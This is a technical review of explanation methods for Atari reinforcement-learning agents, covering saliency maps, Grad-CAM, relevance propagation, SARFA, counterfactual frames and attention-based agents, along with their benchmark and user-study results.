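Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of strong agents, covering three episodes of 2,000 frames each, and noted what stood out. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. When they watched ordinary video, they thought the agent was luring the opponent's paddle to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

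The saliency maps, however, showed that while the ball approached and the agent lined up the shot, its own paddle was bright and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. After the shot, only the ball was bright. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by using a precise series of actions it had learned that almost always wins the point, so it had little need to watch the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent.

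Greydanus and colleagues measured how the network's output changed when they blurred parts of the screen. It changed when they blurred the paddle and barely changed when they blurred the ball, but they inferred the reason. In the 2017 workshop version, they wrote that the agent ignores the ball "probably because" the movements are deterministic. They dropped the "probably" in the 2018 paper without a new experiment.

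It is unclear whether the paper's version of Pong was deterministic, because the paper does not name it. According to the Farama Foundation, both Pong-v0 and Pong-v4 repeat each action for a random number of frames, from two to four, and v0 also has sticky actions. The paper's published Breakout code uses Breakout-v0, which has both sources of randomness. If the Pong agent trained on Pong-v0, a fixed list of button presses would be an unreliable way to win.

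Memory is a simpler explanation. The procedure blurs the ball only in the current frame, while the agent's LSTM still holds information from earlier frames. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so an agent that registered it a few frames ago may gain little from the latest frame. An agent that tracks the ball could therefore produce the same map as one that ignores it. In a blog post, Greydanus, the lead author, called memory "one major limitation" of the technique. Blurring the ball throughout its approach, and letting the memory update from the blurred frames, would better test whether the agent needs to see it. The researchers do not report trying this.

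In a preliminary test of memory, the researchers shrank every number in the LSTM's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest immediately before the ball touched the paddle. Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. The Pong result fits the idea that the agent plays its shot from remembered information, but as the researchers point out, the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Comparing the memory score with the total blur score in the same frames would help distinguish the two explanations. Even with that comparison, shrinking the whole memory cannot show what it contains.

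The bright ball after the shot also needs careful interpretation. The researchers say that neither paddle can affect the outcome at that point, so the ball is changing the network's output without guiding a move that matters.

Their maps also shifted slightly towards the ball as the agent improved during training, so "it ignores the ball" describes at most one phase of a rally. This interpretation does not carry over to other Pong agents, some of which depend heavily on the opponent's paddle.

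### Aiming in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell from ordinary video whether the agent was targeting individual aliens or just firing at dense groups. In the saliency videos, the value map at first still highlighted an alien the agent had just destroyed, while another alien became bright on the policy map. The agent then shot at this second alien, which became bright on the value map.

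Greydanus and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated aiming strategy in which the policy and then the value estimate "track" a target. They measured the order of events, and it makes sense that the value estimate would depend on an alien that is about to earn points. But they inferred that the agent selected this alien as a target. An agent that fires whenever anything is above the cannon would also be sensitive to whichever alien was there. One could test between these explanations by removing the highlighted alien while leaving others within reach, and seeing whether the agent changes course or keeps firing in the same place.

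Both maps also highlighted the area above the cannon. The researchers suggest that the agent may be checking whether it has shelter from enemy fire or a clear shot. These two purposes would call for different moves.

### Tunnelling in Breakout

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, as Zahavy and colleagues' maps of network activity show. Greydanus and colleagues found that the site of the tunnel became bright suddenly, though they had expected it to be bright from early in the game. In one example, the value map highlighted little at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

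The sudden change is in the value estimate, which does not choose the agent's actions. Blurring the left side of the wall changed how much reward the network predicted. That would happen if the agent were deliberately aiming there, but also if it were just returning the ball and had learned that a nearly finished tunnel tends to be followed by many points. Evidence for a mode that controls the paddle would have to come from the policy map, which mostly highlighted the ball and the paddle in the frames illustrating how the agent learned.

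*Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, part of the xaitk-saliency software toolkit for saliency maps, repeats this experiment with the original trained agent in a newer version of Breakout with sticky actions. The agent still tunnelled. The area above the paddle and around the ball affected both outputs, and holes in the wall strongly affected the value estimate. These results help confirm the measurement. But the re-run also suggests that the agent has learned to make holes in order to get the ball behind the wall, which again infers an intention from a prediction of reward. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested the tunnelling interpretation by changing the game itself.

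Greydanus and colleagues also compared versions of each agent saved every ten million frames of training. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused. Later, the value map highlighted the upper left corner, and the policy map highlighted the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the cannon. Fully trained agents appeared to aim, even at the high-value ship at the top of the screen.

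These comparisons show how sensitivity changes, but they are a poor record of how the less-trained agents played, because the frames came from games played by fully trained agents. The map for a half-finished tunnel, for example, shows how a network that has barely learned to return the ball responds to a screen it might rarely reach by itself.

### Agents that play badly

The maps may be more useful for finding out why an agent fails. In three other games, agents trained with the same method never beat the human baseline, and the researchers looked for important objects that the policy maps did not highlight.

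| Game | Bright on the map | Dark on the map | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | Corridors | Ghosts and Pacman | Corridors serve as a stand-in for Pacman's position, and the reward does not teach the agent to avoid ghosts |
| Frostbite | The goal at the top of the screen | The platform the agent should jump to next | The policy is stuck on a distracting object |
| Enduro, a racing game | Distant mountains | A rival car | The agent presumably uses the mountains to navigate |

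Ms. Pacman is the best example of what the method can do. The dark ghosts led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost scores zero. A person understands that being caught is bad, but the agent receives no penalty and has to learn this from the points it misses afterwards.

The game does lack the penalty, but we can only infer that this made the agent insensitive to ghosts. The inference is plausible, and someone could test it by adding a penalty, retraining the agent and making new maps. The researchers left using such findings to guide agents for future work. The dark ghosts on the map also suggest insensitivity, but as with any dark region, the network may still recognise what was blurred. The agents' failure to avoid the ghosts makes this reading more believable than the map alone would.

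### Hint pixels

The problem with all of these readings is that nobody knew beforehand what the agents relied on. The researchers therefore built agents for which they had a good idea of this. They took a strong agent as an "expert" and added a few hint pixels to the top of each frame. The brightness pattern of these pixels showed the expert's most probable action.

They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from labelled examples instead of game rewards. The "overfit" agents received correct hints and could cheat by reading them, while the control agents received random hints and had to use the rest of the screen. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human baselines.

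In Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, the saliency maps clearly showed which agents were overfit, which ordinary video had not. The hint pixels were bright in the overfit agents' maps. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can find a cue the agent uses.

This is an easy test, though, because the hints are small, always appear in the same place, and sit far from the ball and paddle during most of play, so a wide blur can remove them cleanly. The workshop version calls the example "contrived". The researchers also don't report scrambling the hints to see whether the overfit agents' scores collapsed, which would have independently confirmed that these agents needed them. And success with a fixed patch of pixels does not validate claims about what the agent does with a cue, such as "the agent is tracking this alien".

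### Can people use the maps?

Greydanus and colleagues showed Breakout videos of an overfit agent and a control agent to 31 students at Oregon State University, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy, and the correct answer was the control agent.

| | Chose the overfit agent | Chose the control agent | Could not tell |
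|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of participants who picked the sounder agent rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. Many participants said they changed their minds after seeing that one agent mostly attended to "the green dots". The improvement is substantial for a group this small, but 13 people still did not pick the sounder agent. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain could come from watching the same games a second time.

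The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without saliency maps, 67.7% thought the overfit agent used the ball, while with the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because its maps highlighted the ball, the paddle and the wall together. The maps helped people notice one suspicious cue, but they did not make it clearer what the agent was doing when several sensible things were highlighted at once.

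*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study at the same university, which avoided the problem of repeated viewing by giving different explanations to different people. The study split 124 participants without AI training into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the agent's predictions for each type of reward, one saw both, and one saw neither. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose what to attack. The researchers made the saliency maps by changing properties of objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy, instead of blurring pixels.

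After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. Overall, participants who saw saliency maps did better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

Participants also predicted each decision before seeing it, which is closer to what a stated strategy should let people do. No group showed signs of improving with practice. For some of the agent's less intuitive choices, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some of the people with both explanations had tried to take account of everything they had seen.

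## Choosing among saliency maps and judging their quality

Blurring patches is one of several ways to make a saliency map. Other methods use the network's internal calculations, remove whole objects, or ignore changes that do not concern the chosen action. Different methods can produce quite different maps of the same frame, and there is no reference map to check them against because nobody knows for certain what the agent relied on.

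### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows how much an action's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If $h_a$ is the score of action $a$ and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, the saliency of that pixel is

$$S(p) = \left|\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

The table of these derivatives for every action and pixel is the Jacobian, so some papers call the result a Jacobian map. For one action, standard software computes the whole map in a single backward pass through the network, whereas a blur map takes 257 forward runs.

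The main advantage of gradient methods is speed. Their main weakness is that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the score for "up" rises with the brightness of the ball until the ball reaches half of full brightness, and then stays flat. The gradient is zero for a fully white ball, even though erasing the ball would remove its whole contribution to the score. Puri and colleagues add that gradient methods require access to the inside of the network and cannot explain programs that are not differentiable, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

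Grad-CAM applies gradients to a deeper layer, where filters respond to larger patterns than single pixels. It first measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer affects the action's score, averaged over all the positions in that filter's output:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}$$

Here $L^k_{ij}$ is the output of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The method then takes the weighted sum of the filter outputs, damps the negative values and enlarges the result to screen size. If a filter responds to the ball and raises the score for "up", the ball appears bright on the map for "up". Each action gets its own map, but the maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of the standard DQN outputs a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 12 × 12 pixels of the 84 × 84 frame.

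In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata applied Grad-CAM to A3C agents. In Pong, they compared an agent trained for at least 40 million frames with one trained for 500,000. The less-trained agent's maps highlighted the ball while the agent moved its paddle up to meet it. The fully trained agent won all 100 test games 21–0, mostly by repeating one routine. It hit the ball high so that the ball bounced down past the opponent, then retreated to the lower right corner.

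The researchers concluded that this agent mostly does not react to the ball, a conclusion that resembles the earlier interpretation of the "kill shot". But they learned about the routine by watching the agent play. They made the maps from frames of a game that one of the researchers played, so the maps show how the agent responds to situations it may never reach by itself.

The maps were more informative in BeamRider, a shooting game in which the player has three torpedoes to save for strong enemies. The agents fired all three at the start of each level. When a person played and held the torpedoes back for 300 frames, the trained agent chose a torpedo-firing action in 219 of them, and its maps were brightest on the torpedo icons even when it chose something else. This suggests that the icons trigger the firing. Erasing them would be an easy test.

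### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the chosen action's score and divides it among the units that produced it. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and continues back to the pixels. The shares in every layer add up to the original score, so the final map shows how that score is divided among the pixels.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe two rules for dividing the shares. The $z^+$ rule passes relevance back in proportion to each input's positive contribution:

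$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_i z^+_{ik}}\,R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $z^+_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to that unit (its activation times its weight), with negative contributions set to zero. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The researchers' own "argmax" rule gives the full 2 to the largest contributor and nothing to the others. They use it between convolutional layers and the $z^+$ rule elsewhere in the network.

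In Ms. Pacman, the $z^+$ rule alone highlighted nearly every object, while the argmax version focused on the area around Pacman. The argmax map is easier to read only because the rule discards all but the largest contribution at each step. If the agent uses many objects at once, the argmax map does not show this.

### Masking whole objects

Removing whole objects comes closer to how people describe a game. Iyer and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Their method finds objects by matching parts of the screen against templates, trains an agent that receives this information as extra input, and then hides one object at a time. The score for an object is

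$$S = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$$

where $Q(s,\hat a)$ is the predicted return for the chosen action $\hat a$ in the original frame $s$, and $s'$ is the frame without the object. If the forecast for "up" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the ball disappears, the ball scores 0.5.

The method scores objects instead of pixels, and the sign of each score shows whether the object raised or lowered the forecast. However, someone has to supply the templates, and the method requires training a new agent, which makes it awkward for explaining an existing one. Puri and colleagues also object that the score doesn't take the other actions into account. If removing the ball lowers the forecast for every action by 0.5, the ball still scores 0.5, although the agent's choice has not changed.

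### Counting only what concerns the chosen action

SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is Puri and colleagues' answer to this problem. For each altered frame, it combines two numbers. The first is the drop in the chosen action's share after a softmax over all the action scores:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

The other number, $K$, measures how far the remaining actions kept their relative standing. SARFA removes the chosen action, applies softmax to the rest, and compares the results before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Then

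$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The final score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

The Pong agent from the earlier example gives scores of 0.2 to "stay", 1.5 to "up" and −0.4 to "down". The table compares SARFA with the blur score, which is half the sum of the squared changes.

| Blurred patch | New scores (stay, up, down) | Blur score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
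|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.015 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| A patch that affects all actions equally | 1.2, 2.5, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A patch that affects only "down" | 0.2, 1.5, 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The blur score ranks the ball last and SARFA ranks it first. SARFA also gives zero to the patch that cannot affect the choice.

The last row is more debatable. Blurring that patch makes "down" the top action, so the patch was part of the reason the agent did not move down. SARFA lowers its score because the blur mostly affects an action the agent did not choose. The lower score may be right for explaining why "up" was attractive, but it understates how much the patch helps explain why the agent moved up rather than down.

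The penalty is also weak for features with small effects. If $\Delta p$ is 0.05, reducing $K$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.095 to 0.091.

Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Forty players each saw 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map for the engine's move and some without:

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
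| Score used by Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Score used by Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps based on Iyer's score were marginally better than no map, but their own figures show that these maps were much worse than no map. In another 100 puzzles, SARFA was also best at picking out the pieces that three strong players considered important.

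These results show that SARFA maps make good hints for chess players, but not that the maps are faithful to the agent, since a map could highlight the pieces a strong player would consider while the program used something else. For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the paper gives only example frames in which SARFA highlights smaller areas. Like the blur maps, SARFA cannot show that an empty space matters. It also tests each feature separately, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

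### Testing maps without an answer key

When *Exploratory Not Explanatory* appeared in 2019, researchers had already tested saliency maps for image classifiers, but the paper found no comparable body of work for game-playing agents. Researchers have since applied two of the image-classification tests to these agents.

The weight-randomisation test checks whether a map depends on what the network learned. It replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, makes a new map, and compares it with the original. Then it randomises the next layer as well, and so on back to the input. If the map still looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot explain the agent's strategy. A map that does change passes the test, but it may still highlight the wrong things.

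When Huber and colleagues applied this test to their argmax maps, the maps changed, but too little when only the fully connected layers were randomized. These layers turn visual features into action scores, so the maps give little information about why the agent chose one action over another.

The deletion test removes pixels from the frame, starting with those the map marks as most important. If the map is right, the action's score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a fully hidden frame and restores the most important pixels first. If the first quarter of the pixels restores 80% of the original score with one map and 20% with another, the first map is better at identifying the pixels the score depends on. Plotting the score after every step and measuring the area under the curve gives a single number for each map.

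Both tests give the network frames that look nothing like the game. Some agents predicted more reward for a fully hidden screen than for the original one. The results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels.

### The Atari benchmark

Huber and colleagues used weight randomisation and insertion to compare five methods on DQNs trained to play Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Two of the methods were the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA. The others were:

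- Occlusion, which covers one small square at a time.
- RISE, which hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results.
- LIME, which divides the frame into segments, deletes combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

The researchers first tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map. At that limit, mapping 2,000 frames would take 100 minutes. They then tested each method on 1,000 frames from every game.

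The randomisation test produced the finding mentioned earlier that the blur score depends little on the output layer unless it counts only the chosen action. Switching from blur to black patches hardly helped. LIME also looked suspicious on one of the three similarity measures, probably because its segments have the same hard edges whatever the weights are.

For the insertion test, the researchers measured two things. A DQN's forecast for an action mixes the value of the present situation with the benefit of that particular action. If the forecasts are 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9, nearly all of each number concerns the situation. The researchers therefore measured the full forecast and also the "advantage", the part that belongs to the action. They hid pixels with either black or random noise. These are the average results for the advantage, where higher is better:

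| Game and hidden pixels | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME (SLIC segments) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Ms. Pacman, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
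| Breakout, noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With black pixels, SARFA was best in three of the four games, but its lead disappeared with noise. A random map also beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders when noise was used. The results varied widely from frame to frame, especially in Breakout.

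The main cause was a match between the kind of damage used to make the map and the kind used to test it. SARFA had used black patches to make its maps. Switching it to blur raised its Ms. Pacman result from −0.74 to 1.12 in the noise test and lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 in the black test. A saliency map therefore mainly predicts how the agent responds to the kind of damage that produced the map. Blurring did not avoid this dependence, although it was meant to.

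For the full forecast with black pixels, Occlusion did best in Ms. Pacman and Frostbite, and LIME did best in Breakout and Space Invaders. The maps also showed the difference between explaining a forecast and explaining a move. None of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected highlighted the game's score display, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but little help in choosing the next move. All the other methods regularly highlighted it.

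On this evidence, SARFA with black patches is the best-supported choice for explaining a DQN's move, at least in games with dark backgrounds. Repeating the map with a second kind of perturbation is advisable, because regions that stay bright in both maps deserve more trust. The benchmark did not include gradients, Grad-CAM or LRP, so it does not show how they compare with the methods it tested.

### Choosing which moments to show

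Even a faithful map explains only one frame, and most frames of a game are uneventful. A strategy summary is a short video of moments chosen to show how the agent behaves overall. Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps add anything to such summaries, using several Ms. Pacman agents. One received the usual rewards, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and a third had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

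They chose the moments with an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for varied situations in which the choice of action matters. It measures a situation's importance as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \text{second-highest}_a\, Q(s,a)$$

If the two best actions have forecasts of 5.0 and 2.0, the importance is 3. An earlier version compared the best action with the worst, but it worked poorly here because the agents had hardly tried some actions, so the forecasts for those actions were unreliable. The new version can miss crucial moments because "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect in this game. When the agent must turn left, both actions can be equally good, which puts the importance near zero.

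The study assigned 133 people from an online work platform to four groups, which saw summaries with either random or important moments, with or without LRP maps. For each agent, participants picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in words. They also chose three times which of two agents should play on their behalf, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

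| Summary | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments clearly raised their object scores, with or without saliency maps. Without maps, it also significantly improved their choice of agent. Adding maps had no significant effect on either task. Among people who saw important moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions than those without (2.13 against 1.50), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

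Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some thought widely scattered highlights meant the agent was good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps may have been part of the problem, because they depended little on the layers that choose the action and mostly highlighted the area around Pacman for every agent.

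The scoring also has a weakness. The researchers decided which objects were correct based on the agents' rewards and the agents' reliance on Pacman's position, but an agent rewarded for eating power pills might find them without responding to the pills on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that the true answer is unknown.

In response to these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents (2022)* replaced the saliency maps with a breakdown of the agent's predicted reward by type. Saliency maps also did poorly in a 2025 study by Towers and colleagues, where people who saw one identified an agent's goal about as often as they would by guessing.

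### Frames that would change the action

A counterfactual frame shows a small change to the screen that would make the agent act differently. If the agent moves left in the original frame but right in a version without one of the aliens, a viewer can see that the alien mattered and how it affected the move. This is closer to a stated strategy than a bright spot on a saliency map is.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues generated such frames for Atari agents. They trained one network to compress a frame while removing information about which action the agent would take, and a second to redraw the frame from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the method nudges the agent's internal representation until a different action becomes likely, then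 redraws the frame with the new probabilities.

The researchers tested the generated frames on 60 people who were not machine-learning experts. Participants watched two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship. They tried to identify the flawed agent, studied 20 explanations, and tried again. Half saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames from a collection of 25 million. Each real frame was the one most similar to the frame being explained, by the agent's internal representation, among those where the agent had acted differently.

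| | Found the flawed agent, video only | Found it after explanations | Named the flaw after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody had named the flaw correctly from the videos alone. The generated frames worked much better, even though they contained visible errors. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, so viewers could not tell which difference mattered.

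This was a favourable test because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated frames, so participants only had to notice which object stayed still. Olson and colleagues also adjusted a training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its frames more visible, which may partly explain the contrast between the two agents.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested such frames by feeding them back to the agents and counting how often the agent took the intended action. With Olson's method, it did so 17% to 18% of the time in Space Invaders, about the rate expected from picking one of the six actions at random. The frames had helped people find a missing object, but most of them did not show what would change the agent's move to the intended one. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it fills the agent's input with four copies of a single frame,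 which removes all signs of movement.

Their own method is based on programs that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It treats frames in which the agent moves left as one kind of picture and frames in which it moves right as another, and learns to translate between them. Training favors frames that look real, that a second network classifies under the intended action, and that the method can translate back into the original. Across five agents, the generated frames produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time. The second network only approximates the agent, so it can classify a frame under the intended action even when the agent would not take that action.

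Huber and colleagues then tested both methods on people, using three Ms. Pacman agents. One focused on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on avoiding ghosts. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and had to pick out the object its strategy centred on, for a maximum score of three points.

| | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
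| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL scored significantly higher than either alternative. However, the researchers recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could apply only to people who had them. These exclusions may have left a more attentive GANterfactual-RL group and exaggerated the method's benefit.

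The better scores did not carry over to the more practical task of choosing which agent would survive longer or earn more points, where neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference. Knowing that an agent chases blue ghosts is not enough to make this choice, because participants also need to know how many points the ghosts are worth and how risky the chase is. Participants were no more satisfied with the new explanations than with none, and several complained about visual errors in the frames.

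A generated frame can also show an impossible situation. One of Olson's Seaquest frames contained two player submarines, although the game has only one. *RACCER (2023)* addresses this by searching the agent's possible future play for situations that are easy to reach and likely to produce the desired outcome. It outperformed GANterfactual-RL on these criteria in two test environments. In a user study, its explanations helped people understand and predict the agent's behaviour.

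## Building the agent around an attention bottleneck

Researchers use saliency maps and counterfactual frames to probe a trained agent from outside. The alternative is to build an agent whose own computation includes a map of the screen. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). All visual information must pass through an attention mechanism to affect their agent's actions, and the mechanism's weights can be drawn over the screen. This method requires training a new agent, so it can't be used to interpret an existing one.

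### From the screen to an action

At each step, the agent processes one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels:

1. Convolutional layers reduce the frame to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with one cell for roughly every 8 by 8 pixels. A ConvLSTM, which keeps a separate memory for each cell, combines the result with earlier frames and outputs 128 numbers per cell.
2. The agent splits these into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120 numbers. The key determines how well a cell matches a query, and the value is the information the cell can pass on.
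3. The agent appends the same 64 fixed numbers, which encode the cell's position, to both. Keys now have 72 numbers and values have 184.
4. A second memory layer, an ordinary LSTM, stores what the agent has gathered so far. A small network turns its state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each.
5. Each query is multiplied with the key of every cell to give an attention logit, and a softmax over all 540 cells turns these logits into weights that sum to 1.
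6. For each query, the agent adds up the values of all the cells in proportion to their weights. The result is an "answer" of 184 numbers.
7. The answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward go into the LSTM, whose output gives the action logits and the value estimate.

In symbols, with $s_{t-1}$ for the LSTM's previous state and $Q$ for the query network, steps 4 to 7 are

$$q^1,\dots,q^4 = Q(s_{t-1})$$

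$$\tilde A^n_{ij} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\tilde A^n_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(\tilde A^n_{i'j'})}$$

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

$$o_t,\, s_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(a^1,\dots,a^4,\,q^1,\dots,q^4,\,s_{t-1})$$

Here $K_{ijl}$ and $V_{ijc}$ are the keys and values of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, $A^n$ is the attention map for query $n$, $a^n$ is its answer, and $o_t$ is the output that determines the action. The last line leaves out the previous action and reward.

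The weighted sums are the bottleneck. The vision layers produce 540 × 120 = 64,800 numbers per frame, and only 4 × 184 = 736 reach the part of the network that chooses the action. The agent learns where to put the attention weights during ordinary training on the game's rewards, together with everything else in the network.

Mott and colleagues call this attention "top-down" because the queries come from the agent's memory rather than the current frame. The paper's main text mentions three convolutional layers, but its detailed specification lists two, whose sizes fit the 27 by 20 grid. Lovering's *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a reimplementation with code snippets but reports no scores.

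### One query on four cells

Suppose the grid had only four cells, and one query gave them attention logits of 4, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 61.0, so the first cell gets a weight of 54.6/61.0, or about 0.89. The table adds two invented value channels, one for what is in the cell and one for its location:

| Cell | Attention logit | Weight | Content | Location |
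|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The answer is about 1.83 for content and 0.61 for location, which is close to what cell A contains. With equal weights, the answer would be 0.88 for content and 0 for location, and the location value would be 0 no matter where the interesting object was.

On the real grid, a cell needs a much larger lead. If one cell had a logit of 4 and the other 539 had 0, it would get only 9% of the weight. It would need a logit of about 8.4 to reach 89%.

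### "What" and "where"

The weighted sum discards the arrangement of the cells. Without the location code, an answer could show that there is a ball but would contain little information about its position. The code consists of products of waves across the height $h$ and width $w$ of the grid, such as

$$S_{ij} = \cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w)$$

where $u$ and $v$ set the frequencies. Four cosine and four sine waves in each direction give 8 × 8 = 64 products.

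Because a key consists of 8 content numbers and 64 location numbers, every attention logit is the sum of two parts:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{ijl}}_{\text{what}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\, S_{ijl}}_{\text{where}}$$

If the location part of the query is zero, the weights go to cells with matching content, such as a ghost, and the location channels of the answer give the ghost's position. If the content part is zero, the weights go to a fixed place, and the content channels describe whatever is there. A query can also use both parts, for example to pick out enemies in the top left corner.

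Mott and colleagues coloured their maps red where "what" was the larger part and blue where "where" was. In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon with a mixture of both, then switched to mostly "what" once it was tracking a car. Another covered the road ahead of the player's car, mostly by location. A third followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content.

These colours can mislead, because adding 5 to the content part in every cell would turn the map redder without changing the weights. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing the parts would fix this.

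### Tripwires and path scanning

In most games, the maps highlighted the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. Mott and colleagues also found two patterns that are more informative about how the agent might play.

The first is the "tripwire". In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the ship, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one of them, the agent moves the other way. In Breakout, attention first spreads over the area around the ball, then narrows to a point on its path. Once the ball reaches that point, the agent moves the paddle towards it.

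The other is path scanning. In Ms. Pacman and Alien, attention runs along the corridors the player could take next. When a ghost is on one path, attention shifts to another path, or the agent takes a different one.

Attention maps have an advantage over blurring because they can highlight a spot that is still empty, as the tripwires show. "It moves away when a bullet comes within this distance on either side" is also much closer to a usable strategy than "it looks at bullets", because it lets a reader predict when the agent will move and in which direction.

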